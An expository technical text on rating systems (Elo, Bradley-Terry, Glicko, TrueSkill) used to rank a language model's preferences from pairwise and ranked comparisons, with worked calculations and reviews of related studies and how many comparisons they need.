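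The order of the results can change Elo scores a lot. Suppose a model picks one task over another in 20 of 30 calls. A batch fit places that task about 120 points ahead regardless of the order, but Elo with K = 32 places it about 80 points behind if the 20 wins all come first.

This sensitivity is useful for rating chess players, because their skill can change and recent games are better evidence of their current level. A language model answering a fixed set of questions does not change in this way. In Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), the doctoral student Roland Daynauth makes the same point about chatbots, which do not change between releases and can play many games at once. Chatbot Arena moved from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023.

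Some researchers have tried to fix Elo by shuffling the results many times and averaging the scores. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two players and reshuffled them. When the players were almost evenly matched, a single order often failed to rank them correctly, but the averages stabilized after about 100 shuffles. Daynauth and colleagues later found that two separate runs of 10,000 shuffles ranked the same two chatbots in opposite orders. The two were presumably very close, and no method can rank near-equals with confidence, but a batch fit gives the same answer every time without shuffling.

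### Comparing the rating systems

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested four rating systems on people's judgments of chatbots: Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko extends Elo with a measure of how uncertain each rating is, an idea that TrueSkill also uses. In the Markov chain, imaginary walkers move between chatbots, usually towards the winner of a comparison, and the chatbots they visit most often rank highest.

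The study used two datasets. The first, from Chatbot Arena, had 244,978 comparisons of 57 chatbots, with 954 to 30,416 per chatbot. The second, from a tool called SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons of 11 chatbots, with 501 to 529 per chatbot.

One test measured how often the final ranking kept the order A, B, C when most people preferred A to B and B to C. Another measured how well scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the number of wins in the rest, using a measure called F1 that ranges from 0 to 1.

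| Rating system | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley-Terry kept the most orders on both datasets, while Elo predicted best on the uneven Arena data. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo because its results varied most with the choice of K. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for most others. They say Bradley-Terry predicted less well because it overrates chatbots with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. The way predictions were measured may also have contributed. The measure averages over pairs of chatbots, so a rarely compared pair could count as much as one with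 thousands of votes, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit weights every vote equally.

The choice of ranking system mattered little on balanced data. The four rankings of the SLAM chatbots had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.74 to 0.94 on Arena. This is the most useful result for preference elicitation, because a researcher who questions a language model decides which pairs to ask about and can balance the data by giving every option the same number of comparisons.

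### The AI Values Dashboard

*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) uses these methods to measure which people, companies and countries language models favour. The models include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The comparisons of people use four questions: which of two people the model would work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome, whom it trusts more to do the right thing, and whom it cares about more.

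The Center for AI Safety, the research organization that publishes the dashboard, uses a complete design with one call in each order. The model gives a brief reason and then picks A or B. A maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry fit turns the wins into latent scores, which the Center converts with the formula

Elo = 1500 + 400 × score / ln 10.

Despite the name, these scores do not depend on the order of the results, because the formula only changes the scale. If the average latent score is zero, the four everyday tasks would be rated about 1681, 1560, 1440 and 1319. The Center does not mention a prior or penalty in its description of the method. Without one, a person who won every counted comparison would have no finite score, and any number the software returned would depend on when it stopped calculating.

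The Center drops refusals and unreadable replies, so they count as a win for neither side. If the model's tendency to refuse depends only on which two names the prompt contains, dropping these replies widens the error bars, because the scores rest on fewer answers, but doesn't bias the scores.

Dropping refusals distorts the scores when refusal depends on which option the model would have picked. Suppose a model would pick a scientist over a controversial politician 60% of the time, but refuses half the times it would otherwise have picked the politician. Out of 100 calls, it picks the scientist 60 times, picks the politician 20 times and refuses 20 times. Dropping the refusals raises the scientist's share to 75% and widens the gap between the two from about 70 Elo points to about 190.

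Dropping refusals also hides how rarely a model is willing to choose. If it refuses 90% of the questions about the politician and picks the politician in the other 10%, the politician wins every comparison that counts. Counting each refusal as half a win for both sides would give the politician a win rate of 55%, only about 35 Elo points above an average opponent. Dropping refusals measures what the model prefers when it chooses, while counting them as half-wins also includes its reluctance to choose. *Social Priors* measures the two separately by giving opting out its own score.

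If a model refuses to answer in only one of the two orders, its answer in the other order still counts in full, with no second answer to cancel the position bias.

The dashboard's method page gives no refusal rates, so the size of these effects is unknown. Its downloadable results label both refusals and pairs where the answer changed with the order as "tie", but the fit treats them differently. A changed answer adds a win for each side, and a refusal adds nothing. The files also list the winner in each order, so a researcher should be able to separate the two cases and refit the scores with refusals as half-wins. The rank of any name that moved a long way between the two fits would depend largely on the questions the model declined to answer.

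## How TrueSkill infers a ranking from partial results

TrueSkill is a rating system that stores an estimate of each option's latent score, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. Each new result changes both. A researcher can stop after any number of comparisons, sort the options by μ, and see from σ which places in the ranking still rest on little evidence.

*TrueSkill* (2006) describes a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel developed at Microsoft Research to match players of similar ability on Xbox Live, an online gaming service. Elo suited the job poorly because it handles only contests between two players, while many Xbox games involve teams or eight players at once. Elo also treats a newcomer's rating as provisional for about the first 20 games. In preference elicitation, the options are the players, so a forced choice is a game between two players and a ranked list is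 a game between several.

### The update after one forced choice

TrueSkill builds on Thurstone's model. An option's appeal on one occasion, called its performance, is normally distributed around its latent score with standard deviation β. TrueSkill adds a second normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to represent uncertainty about the latent score itself.

On Xbox Live, every player started with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.33), and β was 25/6 (about 4.17). Many later users keep these defaults. The starting value of 25 is arbitrary, but the ratio of σ to β reflects an assumption about how decisive the choices will be. An option that leads by one β has a 76% chance of winning. The default ratio of two implies that, in half of all pairs, the leading option wins more than 91% of the time.

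Suppose option i beats option j, and draws cannot happen. The update, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) restates, starts from four quantities:

c² = 2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²

t = (μᵢ − μⱼ) / c

v = φ(t) / Φ(t)

w = v(v + t)

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t. Φ is the same function as in Thurstone's formula, and Φ(t) is the probability that the old estimates gave to this result. The new means and variances are:

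new μᵢ = μᵢ + v × σᵢ²/c

new μⱼ = μⱼ − v × σⱼ²/c

new σᵢ² = σᵢ² × (1 − w × σᵢ²/c²)

new σⱼ² = σⱼ² × (1 − w × σⱼ²/c²)

The formulas follow from what we learn from a single answer. Before the question, the difference between the two performances has a normal distribution with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and standard deviation c. The answer tells us only that the difference was above zero. Cutting off the part of the curve below zero raises the mean by cv and reduces the variance by the fraction w. TrueSkill divides this rise in the mean into three parts. A share of σᵢ²/c² raises the winner's estimated score, and a share of σⱼ²/c² lowers the loser's. TrueSkill attributes the remaining 2β²/c² to chance variation on that occasion.

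If the limerick and the mortgage are both new, the default values give c² = 173.6 and c = 13.18. Their means are equal, so t = 0, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637. If the model picks the limerick, the estimated difference in performance rises from 0 to 10.5. TrueSkill attributes 40% of this difference to each option's score and the remaining 20% to chance, so the limerick's μ rises to 29.2 and the mortgage's falls to 20.8. Each variance shrinks by about a quarter, which reduces both values of σ from 8.33 to 7.19.

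An upset between unequal options shows the effect of σ. Suppose the limerick has been compared many times and has μ = 30 and σ = 2, while the temperatures have been compared only a few times and have μ = 22 and σ = 6. The limerick should win 82% of the time.

| | Before | If the limerick wins | If the temperatures win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick: μ | 30.0 | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| Limerick: σ | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
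| Temperatures: μ | 22.0 | 20.7 | 28.1 |
| Temperatures: σ | 6.00 | 5.40 | 4.72 |

Whatever the result, the temperatures move nine times as far as the limerick, because their variance is nine times as large. Elo with a fixed K would move both options by the same amount. TrueSkill replaces K with σ²/c, which is large for a new option and shrinks as results accumulate.

The table also shows that σ falls after either result, and more after the upset. Without draws or drift (an allowance for scores that change over time), no result can raise σ. Contradictory answers therefore lower σ, as consistent ones do.

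How much the extra number helps depends on the task. Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on test games of Halo 2, an Xbox shooting game. In two-player games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. When eight players all fought each other, the error rates were 30.8% for TrueSkill and 32.1% for Elo. Elo did slightly better in games between small teams. TrueSkill's advantage was larger when each system predicted the games that the other rated as closest. In two-player games, TrueSkill's error rate on this test was 30.8% and Elo's was 40.6%.

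### How a ranked list enters

For a ranked list, TrueSkill assumes that each option has one performance and that the list orders the options by performance. A list of k options therefore gives k − 1 constraints, one for each pair of neighbours (first above second, second above third, and so on), and these imply the order of every other pair.

The constraints affect each other, so the algorithm cannot simply apply them once and stop. Suppose a model ranks three new tasks in the order limerick, mortgage, dinners:

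1. The limerick is above the mortgage. Taken alone, this puts the estimated gap between their performances at 10.5, as in the forced choice.
2. The mortgage is above the dinners. Step 1 lowered the mortgage's estimated performance, so this result is mildly surprising. It puts the gap between the mortgage and the dinners at 8.0 and raises the estimate for the mortgage again.
3. The algorithm returns to the first constraint. Because the mortgage now looks stronger, the gap between the limerick and the mortgage shrinks from 10.5 to 7.9.
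4. The algorithm returns to the second constraint, and the gap between the mortgage and the dinners also settles at 7.9. Further rounds change neither gap by as much as 0.01.

This procedure is called expectation propagation. Each constraint affects its neighbours through messages in the form of normal distributions. Before applying a constraint again, the algorithm removes that constraint's earlier message, so no result counts twice. Once a constraint has cut off part of a distribution, the distribution is no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

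In the example, the three tasks end with μ at 31.3, 25.0 and 18.7, and σ at 6.70, 6.24 and 6.70. These approximate values are within about 0.01 of those from an exact calculation under the same assumptions.

The middle task has the smallest σ because it has a neighbour on each side, while the top task has none above it to limit its score. The effect is larger in a Microsoft Research example with eight new players, where the first and last players end with a σ of 5.75 and the middle two with 4.87. For the same reason, one long list gives less precise scores for a model's favourite and least favourite options than for the ones in between.

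TrueSkill also avoids the double counting that comes with rank breaking, because it assumes a single performance per option. This benefit is lost if the researcher first splits the list into implied pairs. Entering the three-task list above as three forced choices, starting with the limerick's two wins, would lower the limerick's σ to 6.50 instead of 6.70, even though the data contain no more information.

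### Draws and the cautious score

TrueSkill allows for draws by means of a margin, ε. If two performances differ by no more than ε, the result is a draw. The margin comes from the share of games between equal players that end level:

P(draw) = 2Φ(ε / (β√2)) − 1.

If 10% of such games are draws, ε is about 0.74. A draw brings the two means closer together and reduces both values of σ. It can be more informative than a win because it limits the difference between the two options from both sides. For example, a draw between two new options leaves both means at 25 but cuts σ from 8.33 to about 6.46, while a win cuts it only to 7.19.

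A forced choice has no draws, so ε is normally zero. A researcher might still record a draw when the model's answer changes with the order of the options. This makes sense if the model is nearly indifferent, but it is misleading if the model has a strong position bias, because every pair then becomes a draw and TrueSkill rates all the options as equally attractive, with decreasing uncertainty. Recording refusals as draws can also mislead, since a model may refuse to choose between two options that it would rank far apart.

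Xbox Live showed players a cautious score, μ − 3σ, instead of μ. This score starts at 25 − 25 = 0 and rises as the player wins games and σ shrinks. Using it kept players with a few lucky wins off the top of the leaderboard. A normal variable falls below μ − 3σ only about 0.13% of the time, although Herbrich and colleagues call this point the 1% lower quantile.

The cautious score suits a leaderboard better than a study of preferences, because sorting by it would make rarely compared options look disliked. In the upset described above, the temperatures ended only 1.2 points behind the limerick on μ, but their cautious score is 13.9 and the limerick's is 23.5, mainly because the model has seen the temperatures less often. Sorting by μ and reporting σ separately avoids this problem.

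### How many comparisons it needs

Microsoft Research has published the minimum number of games that TrueSkill needs to find a player's level when everyone plays for themselves:

| Players in each game | Games per player |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 16 | 3 |

These figures come from the counting argument that gives the minimum number of lists, with the simpler n log₂(n) in place of log₂(n!). Each game uses k players, so the number of games per player is about

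k × log₂(n) / log₂(k!).

The published figures match this formula for n = 50, rounded up, so they describe how quickly TrueSkill could place a player on one of 50 levels if the better player always won. They grow with the number of options. *GitRanking* (2022), which used TrueSkill to order topics on the software platform GitHub, also estimates that placing a new topic takes around 12 comparisons.

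Microsoft Research found that real players need two to three times as many games as the formula gives, because the better player sometimes loses and skills change. For 3,600 tasks, the formula gives 24 forced choices per task, so a realistic number would be between 47 and 71. Anthropic used 50 Swiss rounds to rank its 3,600 tasks, which is within this range.

The formula also assumes that the outcome of every game is hard to predict. Xbox Live matched players by match quality, which is highest when both players have the same μ and a small σ. Herbrich and colleagues' point that unpredictable games are also the most informative is only partly true for a researcher choosing pairs. Two new options have a match quality of 0.45, and a forced choice between them cuts their variances by 25%. Two established options with equal means and σ = 1 have a match quality of 0.97, but a forced choice between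 them cuts their variances by less than 2%. A researcher who chose pairs by match quality alone would keep asking about near-ties that more questions barely help to resolve. *GitRanking* used a separate program, ASAP, to choose its pairs.

### Batch ranking with TrueSkill

The savings grow when a researcher combines TrueSkill with batch ranking. The researcher shuffles the options, splits them into lists of five, and asks the model to order each list. TrueSkill turns the results into scores, and the researcher groups options with similar scores into new lists. The process repeats until the ranking stops changing or σ is small enough.

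With 25 options, the first round takes five calls. If all the options start from the default values, those in each list end up with ratings of about 33.7, 28.7, 25.0, 21.3 and 16.3, from first place to last. The second round can then rank the tied options against each other by putting the five winners in one list, the five runners-up in another, and so on. If a winner finishes last among the winners, this could also show that its original list was unusually weak.

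For so few options, the method may not save any calls. The formula gives about 17 lists of five for 25 options. Doubling or tripling this to allow for noise gives 34 to 50, which is more than the 30 lists needed to cover every pair. The advantage appears with larger sets. For 1,000 options, the formula gives about 1,440 lists, or roughly 2,900 to 4,300 with the same allowance. Covering every pair would take at least 49,950. The noise allowance comes from Xbox players, and a language model's orderings may be more or less noisy.

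*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) applies the same combination to system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before a conversation. In each round of training, it ranks a batch of system prompts by their results and enters the ranking into TrueSkill. The scores carry over from one round to the next. They measure how well each system prompt works, not which one the model would prefer.

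### How well it fits the preferences of a model

TrueSkill has a clear advantage over a plain Bradley-Terry fit because its built-in prior keeps every score finite, even for a perfectly consistent model. Other parts of its design suit game players better than language models.

One of these is drift. Before each game, TrueSkill adds a small amount, τ², to the variance of each player's score, because the player's skill may have changed since the last game. On Xbox Live, τ was a hundredth of the starting σ, or about 0.083. Drift stops σ from shrinking indefinitely. Between evenly matched options, σ levels off at about 0.8, where each new result removes only as much uncertainty as the drift adds. Drift also makes older results gradually lose their influence.

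Allowing for drift makes sense in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning*, where training changes the language model between rounds. A researcher measuring the preferences of a fixed model should set the drift parameter, τ, to zero.

The order of results affects TrueSkill scores even without drift. Suppose the limerick and the mortgage start from the default values and each beats the other once. After the first comparison, the winner rises to 29.2 and the loser falls to 20.8. The second result is an upset that moves both scores by 5.7 points, so the first winner finishes on 23.5 and the second on 26.5. The two tasks have identical records, but TrueSkill puts the more recent winner three points ahead. The difference shrinks as results accumulate, but it can still change the ranking of tasks with similar scores.

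As with Elo, some researchers reduce the effect of comparison order by averaging over many orders. Schumacher, Frishkoff and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Relative Difficulty of Single Sentences With and Without Surrounding Context*, asked people which of two sentences was harder to read. They compared each of 120 sentences with five others, which gave 300 of the 7,140 possible pairs. Seven people judged each pair with the sentences in each order, giving 4,200 judgments. The researchers entered every judgment separately, treated "I don't know" as a draw, ran TrueSkill 50 times and averaged the rankings. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) similarly averages both μ and σ over ten random orders.

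Averaging removes the accidental advantage of recent winners, but each run still ignores some of the information in the results. The computer scientist Coulom gives an example in which two new players, A and B, play many games against each other and none against anyone else. If A then plays established opponents and A's rating changes, B's rating should change too, because the earlier games showed how B compares with A. A system that updates only the ratings of the players in each game doesn't change B's rating. The same can happen to any task that the model compared mainly with one other task early in the study.

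*TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) solved both problems by extending expectation propagation from a single game to the whole set of results. The algorithm goes through the results repeatedly. For each one, it removes the result's previous effect on the scores and calculates a new one from the current estimates. It stops when the scores no longer change, and by then the order of the results within a period doesn't affect them.

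The "through time" part links each player's score in one year to their scores in the years before and after, which allowed Dangauthier and colleagues to compare chess players from 1850 to 2006. A study of a fixed language model needs only one period, so it doesn't need these links. The extra passes require little computation. Processing the 3.5 million chess games took less than ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

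With one period, no drift and repeated passes, TrueSkill is close to a Thurstone fit with a normal prior. A Bradley-Terry fit with a similar prior should produce much the same ranking from the same forced choices. TrueSkill still adds a convenient way to include ranked lists and a σ for every option.

*TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025), an article that presents software for the method, works through a circular triad in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. All three players start at μ = 0 and σ = 6, with β = 1 and no drift. A single pass puts a at −2.7 and b at 0.1, and the same formulas put c at 0.2, so a, which lost the last game, finishes well behind. Repeated passes put all three at zero, as the symmetry of the results requires, and reduce σ from 6 to 2.4.

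σ has fallen by more than half, although no ranking fits the three results. Like Bradley-Terry, TrueSkill treats the triad as noise, and it counts the results as evidence about the latent scores whether or not that explanation is right. A language model that truly preferred each option to the next in a circle would produce the same numbers. σ measures uncertainty about the latent scores on the assumption that latent scores exist, so a small σ cannot support that assumption.

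Even under TrueSkill's own assumptions, a σ of 2.4 is too small. The three games only compare the players with each other, so they give no information about the players' average score. An exact calculation would therefore leave every σ at 6/√3 (about 3.5) or higher. TrueSkill goes below this limit because it stores a separate distribution for each player and discards the correlations that the games create between their scores. A group of tasks that the model never compared with tasks outside the group can therefore end up with small σ values, although nothing is known about where the group belongs in the overall ranking.

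TrueSkill also has no term for position bias. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias along with the scores, but standard TrueSkill software cannot, so a researcher has to cancel the bias by varying the order of the options.

### What researchers have measured with it

No published study appears to have used TrueSkill to rank a language model's own preferences. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* uses Bradley-Terry instead to rank 3,302 values for several models. In the closest uses of TrueSkill, a model makes other kinds of judgments.

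In *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), a model sees two questions and picks the one it is more confident of answering correctly. TrueSkill turns these choices into a confidence score for each question, which the study rescales to 0–100. The procedure is the same as pairwise elicitation and the choices concern the model itself, but being sure of an answer is different from wanting to give it. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* has a model compare phrases that doctors use to express doubt, and the resulting order describes how the model understands them.

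Two other studies from 2025 use TrueSkill to measure the abilities of models. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes a tournament in which language models write test questions for each other. Each question asks what a short piece of code will output, so a computer can check the answer by running the code. All the models answer every question, including their own. Gould and colleagues repeat each question with the answer choices shuffled until their estimate of a model's chance of answering correctly has a standard deviation below 0.05. In their main scoring method, the model with the higher chance wins, but a difference of less than 0.05 counts as a draw.

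The main tournament had six models and 50 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 finished far ahead, while some of the others were hard to separate. In another test, four weaker models wrote the questions and two stronger models only answered them. The ranking of the four weaker models stayed stable, and the questions still separated the two stronger ones.

Gould and colleagues update TrueSkill once for every pair of models, so six models produce 15 updates. Each model's one result is therefore counted as five separate performances, which makes σ smaller than it should be. Entering the six results as one ranked list, with ties where needed, would count each result once.

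The other study, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025), compares rating systems directly. Cao and Zhao had eleven models debate the answers to 50 exam questions. In each debate, one model defended the official answer, another argued for a different one, and GPT-4o judged without knowing which answer was official. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping roles, for 5,500 debates in total. Cao and Zhao then added a twelfth model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the test questions, and checked how much the existing scores changed.

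| Model | TrueSkill before | TrueSkill after | Bradley-Terry before | Bradley-Terry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 492.0 | 489.4 | 1963 | 1981 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 468.1 | 468.2 | 1881 | 1904 |
| Mistral Large | 447.8 | 447.9 | 1731 | 1755 |
| Mistral 7B | 281.7 | 281.8 | 1015 | 1039 |

Cao and Zhao conclude that TrueSkill is more stable because most of its scores hardly changed, while the Bradley-Terry scores rose by 18 to 28 points. They reject Elo because its scores depend on the order of the results, but TrueSkill's scores also depend on the order when it processes the results only once.

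The comparison with Bradley-Terry is also weaker than it looks. A rise of 23 points in every Bradley-Terry score changes no prediction, because the zero point is arbitrary. Apart from this common rise, the Bradley-Terry scores moved relative to each other by at most 10 points, about 1.1% of the 948-point gap between the best and worst models. The TrueSkill scores moved relative to each other by up to 3 points, about 1.4% of a 210-point scale. The gap between the top two models shrank by 11% under TrueSkill and by 6% under Bradley-Terry. Neither system changed the order of the original eleven models, and both orders matched a simple count of debates won.

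## How accurate a ranking is when most pairs were never asked

A ranking inferred from a small share of the pairs can be wrong for three reasons. Some of the language model's answers are noise. The researcher asked about few pairs, so the order within each of the others has to be inferred from chains of comparisons. And the statistical model may not fit, meaning that no set of scores reproduces the language model's choice probabilities. Repeating questions reduces the effect of noise, and asking about new pairs gives direct evidence of orders that were previously inferred. Neither fixes a poor fit, because more answers only make the estimates of the best-fitting scores more precise, and even those scores don't match the choice probabilities.

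The usual test is to hold out some pairs, fit scores to the rest, and count how often the scores predict the choice on the held-out pairs. All three errors lower this accuracy, but the researcher can measure how much noise alone would lower it. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos Preview's answers differed from its majority answer 8% of the time, so even a perfect ranking could predict only 92% of such answers. If accuracy stays well below that limit as the researcher adds pairs, the statistical model probably doesn't fit.

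To test whether a single ranking fits a language model's choices, Chawla and colleagues calculated how inconsistent those choices would be if the model followed one ranking with random noise. The seven models they studied were more inconsistent than that in nearly every case, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

Bradley-Terry can fit the pooled results from several wordings poorly even if it fits each wording perfectly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) analyses this problem for chatbots that different users judge on different tasks, and it also arises with different wordings. Suppose that in one wording the limerick scores 4 points above the dinners and wins 98% of the time. In two other wordings it scores 1.5 points below and wins 18% of the time. Its average lead is (4 − 1.5 − 1.5)/3,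 or 0.33 points, yet it wins only 45% of all calls. A Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled calls puts the dinners first, however many calls there are. That ranking is right for predicting choices under a random wording but wrong for measuring the average strength of the preference.

Recovering the average score takes several calls in each wording. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number needed grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average scores. If an option wins W of d calls, one of their methods estimates its lead as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Four wins out of four give an estimated lead of 2.08, whereas the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate would be infinite. This method's bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the limerick example, the researcher would need 14 calls in each wording before the expected average favoured the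 limerick.

### Why neighbours take most of the questions

Under Bradley-Terry, when one option scores higher than another by a small gap of g points, the model picks it with a probability of about 1/2 + g/4. A researcher needs about 11/g² calls to be 95% sure which of the two scores higher, so halving the gap quadruples the number of calls.

Suppose 100 options are spread evenly over six points. Neighbours then differ by 0.06 points, and the higher one wins 51.5% of the time. Telling two neighbours apart directly takes about 2,900 calls, while two options ten places apart take about 30. Settling all 99 neighbouring pairs this way would take about 290,000 calls.

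Putting neighbouring options in the wrong order barely affects a rank correlation. If a ranking of the 100 options swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on, every option would be in the wrong place, but Spearman's rho with the true ranking would still be 0.9994 and Kendall's tau would be 0.98. A high correlation therefore shows that the broad order is right but is almost no evidence that the exact positions are.

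The number of comparisons needed for an exact order grows roughly as n log n, under conditions that matter in practice. The counting argument gives a lower limit of log₂(n!), which grows at this rate. Aiyer and Shao give an upper limit. With the method that estimates a lead as H(W) − H(d − W), the number of contexts (combinations of a user and a task) that a researcher must sample is at most a constant times

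(n/Δ²) × log(n/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong ranking. Each context needs a number of calls proportional to log(1/Δ). If Δ and δ stay fixed, the total grows as n log n. The proof assumes that answers within a context follow Bradley-Terry with a known noise level, that repeated answers are independent, and that no two options tie.

The fixed gap is the hardest condition to meet. Aiyer and Shao's scores lie between 0 and 1, so among n options at least two neighbouring ones are at most 1/(n − 1) apart. Adding options to the same range shrinks Δ, so the upper limit grows at least as fast as n³ log n. The n log n rate still applies if a researcher only wants to separate options that differ by some fixed amount.

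### How small a share of the pairs is enough

In comparative assessment, a language model repeatedly picks the better of two texts, and a statistical model fitted to its choices ranks all the texts. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* that with many texts, as few as 2% of the comparisons gave results close to those from the full set. They used the probabilities that the judge assigned to the letters labeling the two texts, which carry more information than its choices alone.

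The largest dataset had 1,056 stories, so comparing every pair in both orders would take 1,114,080 model calls. The scores mostly settled once each story had been in ten comparisons, about 1% of those calls. When Mistral 7B judged coherence, the ranking's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.383 after five comparisons per story, 0.386 after ten and 0.389 after fifty.

These correlations are low because the judge disagrees with people, and more comparisons would not change that. If the error from leaving out comparisons is unrelated to the human ratings, the ratio of the correlations, 0.386/0.389, suggests that the ranking from ten comparisons per story correlates at about 0.99 with the ranking from fifty.

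The share of pairs needed for an accurate ranking depends on the number of options. With 25 options, 2% of the 300 pairs is six pairs, but a researcher needs at least 24 to link all the options together. Liusie and colleagues also ranked sets of 16 summaries, where the full design takes 240 calls. With 48 calls, or 20%, a Bradley-Terry fit to the probabilities from one judge, FlanT5-3B, had a correlation of 0.426 with human ratings, compared with 0.443 with all 240. When they used simple win rates instead, the correlation fell much further, from 0.436 to 0.341. The number of comparisons per option is a better guide to accuracy than the share of pairs, and the scoring method matters most when that number is small.

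In a 2025 follow-up, two of the same researchers chose the pairs more carefully. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, select the pair with the highest probability of reordering, meaning the chance that the two options really belong in the opposite order. If option i currently leads option j, this probability is

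Φ(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)/√V),

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the estimated scores and V is the variance of the estimated difference. It is high when the scores are close or when the data say little about the gap between them.

Fathullah and Gales compared this rule with an older one that picks the pair expected to reduce overall uncertainty the most. For the sets of 16 summaries, they counted how many comparisons each rule needed to reach 90% of the correlation with human ratings that the full set of comparisons gives. With FlanT5-3B as the judge and one call per comparison, the new rule cut the number from 83 to 28 for coherence and from 30 to 19 for fluency, where it saved the least. Across models, it roughly halved the number.

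Even 28 comparisons are fewer than the 45 error-free forced choices needed to determine the order of 16 options. Fewer can be enough here because the target is 90% of a correlation of about 0.5, which a ranking can reach with many neighbouring options in the wrong order.

The rating system also matters when data are sparse. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that looks for scores whose order contradicts as few of the results as possible. It replaces the count of contradictions with a smooth approximation that a computer can minimize step by step. In simulated tournaments with noisy results, this method came closest to the true ranking when 59% or more of the data was missing. Most studies of preferences over large sets leave out a larger share than that. However, the method's other tests used election data and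 players of the board game Diplomacy, not language models' preferences.

Soft Condorcet Optimization can disagree with Bradley-Terry even when no data are missing. Suppose a language model answers each of three pairs five times. It picks C over A three times, C over B three times, and A over B all five times. When every pair is asked equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks by total wins, so A comes first with seven and C second with six. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts C first, because it guarantees first place to any option that beats every other one head to head. But a 3–2 result is weak evidence, and Bradley-Terry's ranking may well be more accurate because it takes the 5–0 result into account.

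### The adaptive procedure in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. These form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers let earlier answers decide which pairs to ask about next. Their version of Thurstone's model gives each outcome its own variance as well as its own mean:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

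The procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher draws a random regular graph, a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears the same number of times, d. For n outcomes this gives nd/2 pairs.
2. The language model answers these pairs, and the researcher fits the means and variances.
3. For every pair not yet asked, a program computes the difference between the two fitted means and adds up the number of comparisons the two outcomes have had so far.
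4. The program keeps the pairs that are in both the lowest P percent for difference and the lowest Q percent for past comparisons, and draws a batch of them at random. If too few pairs qualify, it loosens both limits, then fills any remaining places with random pairs.
5. The language model answers the new batch, the researcher refits the scores, and the process returns to step 3.

The initial random graph gives every outcome some comparisons. If each outcome appears in at least three pairs, the graph almost certainly connects all the outcomes when the set is large, which puts their scores on one scale. The limit on differences then directs questions towards pairs with similar scores, while the limit on past comparisons stops a few outcomes from taking up all the questions.

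Adding T batches of κ pairs each brings the total to nd/2 + Tκ pairs. For example, with 500 outcomes, d = 10 and ten batches of 250, the total is 5,000 pairs, about 4% of all possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each prompt ten times in most of their experiments. At that rate, a pair shown in both orders takes 20 calls, so 5,000 pairs would take 100,000. They found that adaptive selection predicted choices more accurately than random selection with the same number of questions. Changing the temperature hardly affected the fitted means (correlations were above 0.99), but the number of samples per prompt had a larger effect.

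Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, report a comparison budget and held-out accuracy for the same approach. They fitted separate rankings for seven language models in four domains. In three domains, each option was a number of lives saved in a particular group, such as 60 giant pandas. In the fourth, the options were political policies. They held out a random 5% of the pairs in each domain and chose adaptively which of the others to ask.

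| Domain | Options | Possible pairs | Mean held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 168 | 14,028 | 98.6% |
| Animals | 156 | 12,090 | 93.7% |
| Countries | 150 | 11,175 | 93.4% |
| Policies | 136 | 9,180 | 92.1% |

Each fit used between 3,542 and 13,572 forced choices, with a median of about 9,100. That median is roughly ten times the minimum needed to rank 150 options if every answer were error-free. If each pair appeared once in each order, the median fit covered about 4,550 pairs, a third to a half of the pairs in its domain. Mean accuracy across the 28 fits was 94.4%, and the lowest was 88.9%.

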